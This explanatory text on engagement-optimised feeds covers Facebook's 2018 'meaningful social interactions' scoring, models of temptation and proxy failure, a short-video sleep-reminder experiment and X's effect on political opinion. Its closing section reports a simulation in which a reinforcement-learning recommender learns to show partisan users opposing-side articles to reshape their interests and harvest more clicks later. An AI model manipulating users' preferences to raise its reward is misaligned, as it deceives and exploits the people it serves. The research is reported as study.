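Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's news feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). He wrote that the feed would show more from friends and family and more posts that prompt discussion, such as a friend asking for advice. Publishers and businesses would get less space, and Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He predicted that the change would lead people to spend less time on Facebook.

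Facebook also had a business reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been posting less about their own lives. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report a fear that users might eventually leave altogether. Facebook's teams never fully worked out why activity was falling, but thought the spread of professional video was probably part of the cause. Metz writes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company came up with its plan quickly, in December 2017.

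Facebook's public aim and its wish to reverse the decline both called for more comments. The public aim also depended on people being glad of the conversation, but a furious argument between strangers would help reverse the decline just as well as a chat between friends.

### What counted as meaningful

Facebook turned "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, into a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
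|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare with text, RSVP | 30 |

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked weights, lists comments at 15 to 30 points, depending on their length. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those adjustments, a holiday photo with 100 likes scored 100 points, the same as a post with three long hostile comments and two angry faces.

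Facebook introduced the five points for emoji reactions in 2017. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the reasoning was that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than pressing "like", so it suggested the post had made a stronger impression. But that impression could be a bad one. Zuckerberg once told a user that people could use the angry face to show they disliked something, although pressing it made Facebook show them more posts of that kind.

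One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible," so at least some staff foresaw the problem. But James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. Both accounts could be true in a company of that size.

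### What the staff found

The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

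That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo that reached a similar conclusion about news and politics.

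Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that attacks its opponents has a motive to blame the algorithm. A partial check comes from an outside study reported in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, which found that engagement with local Republican parties' pages in the United States rose markedly on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter. This makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, but the researchers cautioned that they could not establish the cause without seeing the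 algorithm.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on false or low-quality political news, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine material. The magazine Reason (2021) objected that critics were leaving out the "love" reaction, which carried the same weight. People used "love" 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry", so it had about 25 times as much influence overall. This is a good reply to the claim that Facebook's formula rewarded anger above everything else. But a feed ranks posts against one another, and if angry reactions cluster on false health claims, the extra points still raise those claims relative to other posts, even if people use "love" far more often overall.

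### Which fixes Facebook made

Staff proposed several remedies, and the simplest was to reduce the value of an angry reaction. Facebook did so in steps:

| Period | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| After the first cut, in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

A July 2019 proposal would have cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. It needed senior managers to accept that different emotions could have different values, and at the last minute the company decided not to launch it worldwide. Some employees made a serious argument against such cuts, pointing out that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

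When Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. In the previous section's terms, this supports Wiener over Marx, because the harm fell when the objective changed under the same owners, and the company kept the new objective. Still, Facebook left the old weight in place for three years, which is a long time given that engineers could change it easily and, as it turned out, without reducing activity.

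Another dispute concerned what Facebook called downstream MSI. The ranking gave a post extra credit if it was likely to attract comments and shares as it passed along a chain of reshares. A user might see a post near the top of the feed because of how strangers further down the chain were likely to react to it. Early tests showed that reducing this credit for political and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. An undated internal Facebook proposal argued for extending the reduction to all posts, because the software that identified political posts missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk.

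Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed a wider change to Zuckerberg. By her account in April 2020, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This supports Marx's explanation more than the angry face example does, since the person in charge knew about a likely harm and put a condition on reducing it. But the condition concerned MSI, which was supposed to measure what was good for users. The documents do not show whether Zuckerberg was protecting the business or still believed in the measure.

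In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. User surveys had prompted a broader effort to show less politics, after criticism of how people had used the site before the attack on the US Capitol that January. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a later fall in the visibility of news to the company's ranking changes. In January 2025 the company, now called Meta, said it would again treat political posts from accounts that users follow more like any other content. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists controls that let users ask for more or less of a kind of post, choose favourite accounts or see the newest posts first. The 2018 points table is therefore out of date, and outsiders do not have an equally detailed one for today's feed.

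### How a higher score can mean a worse post

Facebook could not measure whether an interaction was meaningful, so its objective, meaningful social interactions (MSI), counted comments, reactions and shares as a proxy. Such a proxy usually rises with the thing it stands for, but a simple model shows how selecting for it can backfire.

Suppose that a post's score P is the sum of two parts, its value to the user V and its temptation T, which is whatever makes people respond to it regardless of value:

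P = V + T

The platform sees only P. Let V and T follow a joint normal distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to two quantities, and set the average of each to zero, so that a post with negative V is worse than the average post. The expected value of a post that scores p is then

E[V | P = p] = p × (var V + cov) / (var V + var T + 2 cov)

Here var V and var T are the variances, which measure how widely posts differ in value and in temptation. The covariance, cov, is negative when more tempting posts tend to be less valuable. Suppose that temptation varies more than value does, with var V = 1 and var T = 4. The covariance then decides whether the score is any use:

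| Covariance | Multiplying factor | Expected value of a post scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.2 | −0.08 | −0.15 |

When value and temptation are unrelated, high-scoring posts are still better than average, even though most of the score is temptation. At a covariance of −1, the score carries no information about value. At −1.2, the factor is (1 − 1.2) / (1 + 4 − 2.4), or about −0.08, so higher-scoring posts are slightly worse for the user.

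The loss grows as the platform chooses from more posts. In the last row, the highest-scoring of 1,000 posts would typically score about 5.2 and have an expected value of −0.4. A post picked at random would have an expected value of 0, so this user would be better off with no ranking.

Suppose the platform counts temptation at half its weight. The factor becomes +0.5, and the best of 1,000 posts has an expected value of about 1.45. The formula still includes a good deal of temptation, but the top of the feed is now much better than average. Facebook made this sort of change to its treatment of the angry face, which was possible because it counted angry reactions separately. The change would have been much harder if users had only one button.

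No one has published these variances for Facebook, and they surely differ between users and topics. Even within the same feed, comments may indicate value under a friend's news and temptation under a political post. That would fit the company's mixed findings that posts from close connections became more meaningful while many users thought their feeds had become worse.

### Users who disagree with themselves

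This model assumes that people are tempted but doesn't explain why. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a possible explanation. In its example, a party host sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

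In their model, each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a thoughtful side, system 2, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. The user sees posts one at a time. If a post appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next without thinking about whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. After each post there is some chance that system 2 has had enough. From then on, further posts give it nothing, while the user still loses time they could have spent on something else. System 2 knows all this in advance and opens the app only if it expects the whole visit to be worthwhile.

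To take an example with invented numbers, suppose each post is worth 1.5 units to system 2 until system 2 is satiated, and nothing after that. The time spent on any post is worth 1 unit elsewhere, so a wanted post brings a net gain of 0.5 and an unwanted one a net loss of 1.

| Feed | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
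| With better posts | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| With more tempting posts | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| With even more tempting posts | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

The figures are averages. System 1 takes over after half the posts in the original feed, two-thirds in the second-to-last row and three-quarters in the last row.

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from six posts to seven. A company that tested both feeds by measuring session length would judge them equally successful, although one made users happier and the other less happy. The fourth feed would keep people even longer, but users can judge with system 2 that the visit is not worth it, so they stay away. Engagement therefore rises steadily as the feed becomes more tempting, until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the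 platform's heaviest users.

The platform in this model has no profit motive. It aims to make its users happy and fails because it treats what they do as proof of what they want. If this is right, a change of ownership would not be enough to fix the problem. The model does not show that real platforms have good intentions. It also assumes that system 2's preferences are the ones that count, which some people would dispute. For example, someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and then feels guilty may have been right to watch them.

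A platform that understood all this might decide to recommend only worthwhile things. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) argue in *Recommendation and Temptation* that this approach often fails too. For example, one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

In their model, people choose whatever has the highest weighted sum of "enrichment" and temptation from everything they could do, on or off the platform. The best recommendation therefore depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Someone about to gamble online may need an enjoyable science programme, because a lecture would not hold their attention. For a student who should be revising, the platform should recommend something dull or nothing at all. Adding an item to a list can also do harm if it is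 tempting enough to displace something better.

The three researchers tested a recommender built on these principles in simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone. It also did better than ranking by clicks or by ratings in a simulation based on real film ratings, though the researchers had to construct the record of what people had been offered. Since the simulated users behave as the theory says people do, the results show that the method can work if the theory is correct. The researchers also say their model suits YouTube or Netflix better than Facebook, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

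### From one user to millions

Neither model covers what happened to the Polish party, which changed what it posted because of the ranking. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, offers a wider account. Functional misalignment is her term for a mismatch between what a system is built to optimise and what people want, need or value, in a system that is working as designed. She proposes three mechanisms:

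- **Observability mismatch.** Quick emotional responses are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a model trained on behaviour mostly learns the former.
- **Feedback loops.** Retraining on behaviour that the ranking has already influenced can turn small early differences into large ones.
- **Collective effects.** Across millions of users, many small pushes towards whatever provokes a reaction can add up to hostility between groups or a false picture of what other people think.

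The best evidence for the second mechanism comes from MusicLab, an experimental website where people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the winners varied widely between identical copies of the site, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. The ranking was not personalised and used no sophisticated software. The third mechanism is harder to establish. Lerman uses it to help explain political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems.

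In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested a loop of this kind on political news. In May and June 2025 they showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each participant clicked on one article and then said whether they would like it, share it or do nothing. People preferred articles from their own side and were slightly more likely to click on articles near the top of the list. Those with the most extreme views said they would like or share about half of what they read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

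A further 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same order. The other gave an article 100 extra points whenever someone liked or shared it, and kept separate rankings for left, centre and right. In the second version, people on the left and right clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. This is probably because the most extreme readers like and share the most, so the articles they choose rise to the top of the list, where more moderate readers on the same side see them.

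D'Ignazi and colleagues connect this result with the 2018 change, which also rewarded active responses and gave more weight to people's own circles. But the experiment's bonus of 100 points for a like or a share was much larger than any value in Facebook's table, where a like was worth one point. The experiment also changed two things at once, and personalisation had the stronger effect in the researchers' simulations, so Facebook's points for comments and reactions may have mattered less than its preference for friends and family. The participants' clicks changed during a short paid task, but this does not show that their opinions changed.

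### The reply that no feed ranks on engagement alone

The claim in Lawfare that feeds don't rank posts on engagement alone was true of Facebook. The company has said that its software can draw on more than 10,000 signals, and its formula lowered the scores of many kinds of harmful posts.

A signal can be part of a ranking formula and still have almost no effect on the ranking. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but a post that dropped from a billion to half a billion stayed at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Live video had a similar advantage. Its weight was as high as 600, and Facebook cut it to 60 only after the attack on the Capitol.

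A fairer test of the reply compares a real feed, with all its other signals, with an unranked one. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited about 800 users and collected roughly ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and ten from the accounts the person followed, newest first. The participants then answered questions about each tweet. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the newest-first feed, and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent.

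The participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so the ranking gave them some benefit. But they did not prefer the political tweets it chose, and those tweets left them feeling worse about their opponents. Twitter's other signals had evidently not cancelled out the effect. The study does not establish which part of the formula was responsible, and a newest-first feed is also biased, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

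## The sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people off the app at night, and late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent. The platform gave a small boost to a few videos for eight days but kept its recommender's goal the same, whereas Facebook in 2018 had changed what its ranking formula rewarded. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) argue in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that people's responses to the boosted videos retrained the recommender, which then kept them watching for weeks after the campaign ended.

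### The experiment

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its registered users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder clips for treated users. The bonus did not guarantee that a clip would appear in the feed, and it stopped once one did, so each person received at most one boosted reminder. Luo and colleagues analysed the logs of 200,000 users, half from each group, and followed them for eight weeks after the campaign.

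About 18.5 per cent of treated users received a reminder. In the control group, 2.3 per cent came across one through ordinary ranking. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the two groups received reminders at nearly the same rate and used the app equally, as expected if the boost worked only at night.

| Period | Increase in late-night use | Increase in total use |
|---|---|---|
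| Campaign week | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| 1 week later | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | 3.6% | No clear difference |

These figures come from weekly records. The headline figures of 14.75 per cent for late-night use and 2.18 per cent for total use come from daily records. They are probably less precise than they look, because the daily analysis counts each user's eight days as separate observations. The weekly analysis avoids this problem, and its late-night increase is still about fifteen times the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. The later increases in total use are much less certain, at about twice their standard errors.

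Only about one treated user in six saw a reminder because of the boost. If these users account for the whole effect, their late-night use rose by an amount equal to 93 per cent of the average for users who saw no reminder. This percentage probably overstates their own proportional increase, because the average includes the third of users who never opened the app at night, but the effect is still large for one short clip.

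### How a reminder could retrain the feed

Luo and colleagues think the ranking model had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It therefore seldom showed them any, which gave them few chances to prove the estimate wrong. The campaign showed these users reminders featuring a celebrity, and they watched. The platform logged the views, and watching a reminder to the end counts in its favour whether or not the viewer then goes to bed. The next update raised the estimate, so the feed kept serving celebrity videos and related entertainment after the boost had ended.

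Engineers call it exploration when a platform shows people items to learn about their tastes, even when the model predicts that other items would do better. The campaign was forced exploration, because it produced data that the ordinary ranking would not have collected. The other part of the theory assumes an inaction zone, a range within which the model's estimate can move without the platform changing the feed. A platform may ignore small changes because updates take money and effort, but nobody observed the zone directly.

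To see how it works, take a group of users whose ideal feed would be 50 per cent celebrity videos, while the model's estimate is 20 per cent. Suppose the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than 10 percentage points. On average, the new estimate is

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × true preference

where w is the new evidence divided by all the evidence, old and new. Let the old evidence be worth 90 units.

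| | Ordinary week | Campaign week |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | 10 units | 60 units |
| Weight w | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| New estimate | 23% | 32% |
| Movement | 3 points | 12 points |
| Celebrity share of the feed afterwards | 20% | 32% |

In the theory, match quality is 1 minus the squared gap between the ideal and actual shares. The campaign raises it from 0.91 to about 0.97, so people watch more.

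A weakness of the theory is that it covers only one period of ordinary evidence. If the platform kept collecting 10 units a week, w would reach 50/140, or 0.36, in the fifth week. The estimate would then have moved by almost 11 points, enough to change the feed without any campaign. The campaign would therefore only have brought the update forward, unless the platform discards old data or the ordinary feed contains too few celebrity videos to provide useful evidence. The difference between the groups might have shrunk because control users caught up in this way, but a gradual loss of interest among the treated users would also explain it.

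### Other explanations

The clips might have raised use because they were new, or because they drew people's attention to the pleasures of late-night viewing. Either effect should have faded soon after the campaign, but the increase lasted at least eight weeks. Habit is harder to rule out, since someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so.

The feeds provide better evidence for retraining. During the campaign week, the share of gaming videos in treated users' recommendations rose by 3.9 per cent and that of anime by 2.2 per cent, while the share of books fell by 2.4 per cent and that of cars by 1.5 per cent. Across 38 categories, the biggest increases tended to be in those that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in fans' feeds before the campaign.

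Treated users played a larger fraction of the videos that the feed offered them in almost every category, with no clear tilt towards celebrity-related ones. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been concentrated in celebrity-related videos. Luo and colleagues infer that the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, stayed the same, which makes it less likely that users played more because they had come to like the whole app more.

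Some results fit the retraining theory less well. Gaming gained more than twice as much share as celebrity entertainment, which is odd if the algorithm mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so if treated users were on the app more at 3 a.m. for any reason, their feeds would contain more of whatever the platform serves then, even if it had learned nothing about their tastes. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help rule this out.

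The increase in late-night use halved when the campaign ended, but most of the larger shifts in the feed stayed about the same size over the next eight weeks. So the new mix of videos probably doesn't explain the whole first-week increase, and people's direct reactions to the clips may have contributed.

The theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the platform had some evidence of their interest but was still uncertain about it. The estimates are highest for this group, at 1.7 per cent, but the differences between groups are small enough that they could be due to chance.

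All users also share parts of the same model, so treated users' data could have changed the control group's feeds and made the measured effect too small. Luo and colleagues therefore call their estimates a lower bound. They also argue that this spillover was limited, because each person's recommendations depend mainly on that person's own history. If so, though, the system had to learn a great deal from one person's response to one clip. Perhaps the clip led to a few related recommendations, and people's responses to those supplied most of the evidence.

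An experiment on Facebook Watch, described in *PIE* (2023), used a design that could settle much of this. Over four weeks it compared four groups:

- One saw exploratory videos, but the model did not learn from the resulting data.
- One saw no exploratory videos but received recommendations from a model trained on exploration data.
- One had both.
- One had neither.

The combination strengthened users' connections with video creators but had no statistically significant effect on how much they watched or whether they returned. So exploration does not automatically increase viewing. The sleep platform could run a similar test by showing reminders and excluding the responses from training. If late-night use still rose just as much, retraining would not explain the increase.

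Research at Google gives another reason for caution. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary tests of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement and miss benefits that arrive later, as the range of available content grows. The sleep reminder, by contrast, had its largest effect immediately.

### Finding preferences or creating them

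The retraining theory assumes that users already had a fixed liking for celebrity content, which the campaign uncovered. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens if recommendations also change what people like. In its simulation, a user's interest in an item shifts slightly each time the user clicks on it or passes it over. The system showed five of 100 items at a time. With every method except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure. The paper calls the loop degenerate because interests move further and further from where they began.

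Exploration usually slows this process. But when Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to a system that knew the user's interests perfectly, the process sped up, because some of the randomly chosen items were even more self-reinforcing. The sleep campaign might have done the same by accident. People may want more celebrity and gaming videos the more they see, in which case the campaign helped create the preference it seemed to reveal. The logs would show people watching more whether the campaign helped create that preference or only revealed it.

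Even when people's preferences are fixed, retraining a recommender more often does not guarantee better recommendations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users. When the recommenders were trained once, users' choices became slightly too similar for a while and then recovered. When the recommenders were retrained repeatedly on behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced, choices stayed more alike than users' preferences justified, and users did not benefit correspondingly more. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbours'.

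However, not all narrowing comes from the recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. Each simulated user's consumption became less varied over time, however often they followed recommendations. When choosing for themselves, the simulated users also tended to return to familiar and popular items, which could narrow their consumption even without recommendations.

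The MusicLab experiment, in which early downloads helped to decide which songs became hits, separated a song's appeal from the effects of feedback. Salganik, Dodds and Watts report in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* that they hid the download counts from some of the 14,341 participants and used those participants' choices as a benchmark for the appeal of each of the 48 songs. The other participants each entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw only the counts from that world. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the benchmark group. It became still more unequal, and harder to predict, when the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of at random. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

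In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the popularity rankings. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best songs recovered in the long run. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what they think is best, their choices encourage later participants to do the same, and the better option gradually catches up.

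Celebrity videos might have been like a good song that had an unlucky start, in which case the campaign rescued them, or equally like a mediocre song that became popular because of a false ranking. MusicLab had a benchmark group to distinguish these cases, but the sleep experiment had no measure of what users wanted that was independent of what the feed had already shown them.

### A defeated aim or a better match

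Judged by its stated aim, the campaign is a fairly clear case of drift, since the company said it wanted less late-night viewing and its system apparently produced more. But the company earns money from time on the app, and it also used the campaign internally to study how changes in ranking affect behaviour. Wiener would have recognised the problem, since the staff wanted people to sleep but left the ranking's goal unchanged, so it still rewarded predicted viewing in the middle of the night. Giving viewing time less weight after 1 a.m. would have been more direct.

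Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between content and users' latent preferences. But in their theory people watch more whenever the match improves, so the extra viewing counts as a better match by assumption. As with Kleinberg and colleagues' bowl of potato chips, consumption alone cannot show whether people were glad of what they got. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they measured engagement and that the effect on welfare remains open. They also suggest that managers could use similar campaigns to discover unmet demand, though they recognise that this conflicts with the aim of improving users' well-being. If a company knowingly used campaigns this way, the extra viewing would no longer be drift.

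The reminder may have worked for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the treatment group, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much sleep people lost, if any. For confidentiality, the platform's late-night viewing figures are given only in standardised units, so the increase of 14.75 per cent cannot be converted into minutes. It would be about a minute and a half if people had been watching for ten minutes, and almost nine minutes if they had been watching for an hour. Even the number of minutes would not show whether people fell asleep later, since some may have been awake anyway and switched from another app. Sleep trackers could measure when people in both groups fell asleep.

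Researchers could measure regret by asking people the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed on the app. They could also offer both groups a night-time limit that is hard to override, like the one in the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues. If treated users watched more but also chose stricter limits, the feed had probably become better at tempting them. If they slept as well as before, chose no stricter limits and preferred the new feed, it could fairly be called a better match. The evidence might also conflict, because some people who lose half an hour of sleep will still say the videos were worth it.

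## X's feed and lasting changes in political opinion

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on X that recorded users' opinions as well as their behaviour, which the sleep study had not done. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that seven weeks on X's ranked feed moved users' political opinions to the right, while seven weeks off it did not move other users back. They studied preference influence, which is a system's effect on what its users want or believe, as opposed to how well it serves wants they already had.

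### Switching the feed on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between two feeds. "For you" ranks posts by algorithm and adds some from accounts the user does not follow. "Following" shows only followed accounts, newest first. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to one feed between July and September and paid them to stay on it. About 85 per cent said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. In total, 4,965 people completed surveys both before and after the experiment.

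About three-quarters of the participants had started on the ranked feed, which is X's default. The study therefore contains two experiments, one measuring the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and one measuring the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
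|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Hostile to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

None of the effects in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The effects of switching on are fairly certain in direction but not in size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, and the one for the Trump investigations from 0.8 to 10.2. The researchers' index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. If the feed had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about four times in 1,000.

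Party loyalty and affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one, did not change in either experiment. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. However, the sample is too small to compare the groups reliably.

### The accounts people kept

Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, ranked and chronological. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 11 per cent of the ranked posts and 27 per cent of the chronological ones, while the share from political activists was about six percentage points higher in the ranked feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one.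 The liberal share was only one point higher in the ranked feed, but liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both.

Besides showing people two or three extra conservative posts in every hundred, the ranked feed changed whom they followed. Among the 2,387 participants whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect, those who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The researchers found no such gap before the experiment.

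This would explain why switching off the algorithm had so little effect. People who leave the ranked feed still follow the same accounts, so their chronological feed shows them posts from activists they first discovered through the algorithm.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participant switched the ranked feed on and then off again. The researchers compared people who had just started using the feed with people who had used it for some time. The University of St. Gallen's announcement, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), describes the asymmetry as very surprising at first, so its researchers probably came up with the explanation based on followed accounts after seeing the result.

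People who choose the chronological feed may also respond differently. They were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than those who used the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. Since the ranked feed is the default, many of these people had presumably used it before switching. If its effects always last, some should already have been present when the experiment began, so the effect on a newcomer might be larger or different.

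*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes another experiment, run during the 2024 American elections, that encouraged young adults to follow particular video creators. When the researchers added quiz incentives to follow progressive-minded creators, participants' policy attitudes moved to the left. Following new accounts can therefore change opinions in either direction, although these participants followed the creators because the researchers had encouraged them to.

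### When changing the user pays

A feed could influence its users by accident, or it could learn to influence them because they engage more once they have changed. A small example with invented numbers shows when a feed would learn to do this.

Suppose a user yields 0.5 units of engagement a day. Pushing some other kind of content yields only 0.3 today, but it has a 20 per cent chance of turning them into a user who yields 0.8 a day from tomorrow on. If the system counts today and n later days, its expected totals are

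Do not push: 0.5 + 0.5n

Push once: 0.3 + (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)n = 0.3 + 0.56n

| Later days counted | Do not push | Push once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.54 |
| 30 | 15.50 | 17.10 |

A system that counts only today does not push the user, but one that counts four or more later days does, because the daily gain of 0.06 has by then made up for the initial loss of 0.2. It could also try again whenever a push failed. Over a 30-day month, a system that kept pushing until it succeeded, or until too few days remained, would collect about 21.5 units on average instead of 15. The calculation does not include the user's own view of the change.

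*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines this possibility. Reinforcement learning, which some recommenders use, trains a system to choose actions that raise its total reward over time. The system is meant to earn reward by recommending things the user already likes and will click. But its recommendations can also change the user's interests, and the changed interests can produce more clicks later. The paper calls user tampering "learnable" if the system can affect those interests and would gain reward by doing so. A system "exploits" user tampering only if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not change users.

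They tested the idea on five simulated users, from strong left to strong right. A learning program made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article. The simulated partisans were designed to become more likely to click on their own side's articles after being shown articles from the opposing side. With left-wing users, the program typically used the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, before switching in the second half to left-wing articles, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to shift the centrist, because no recommendation could change that user.

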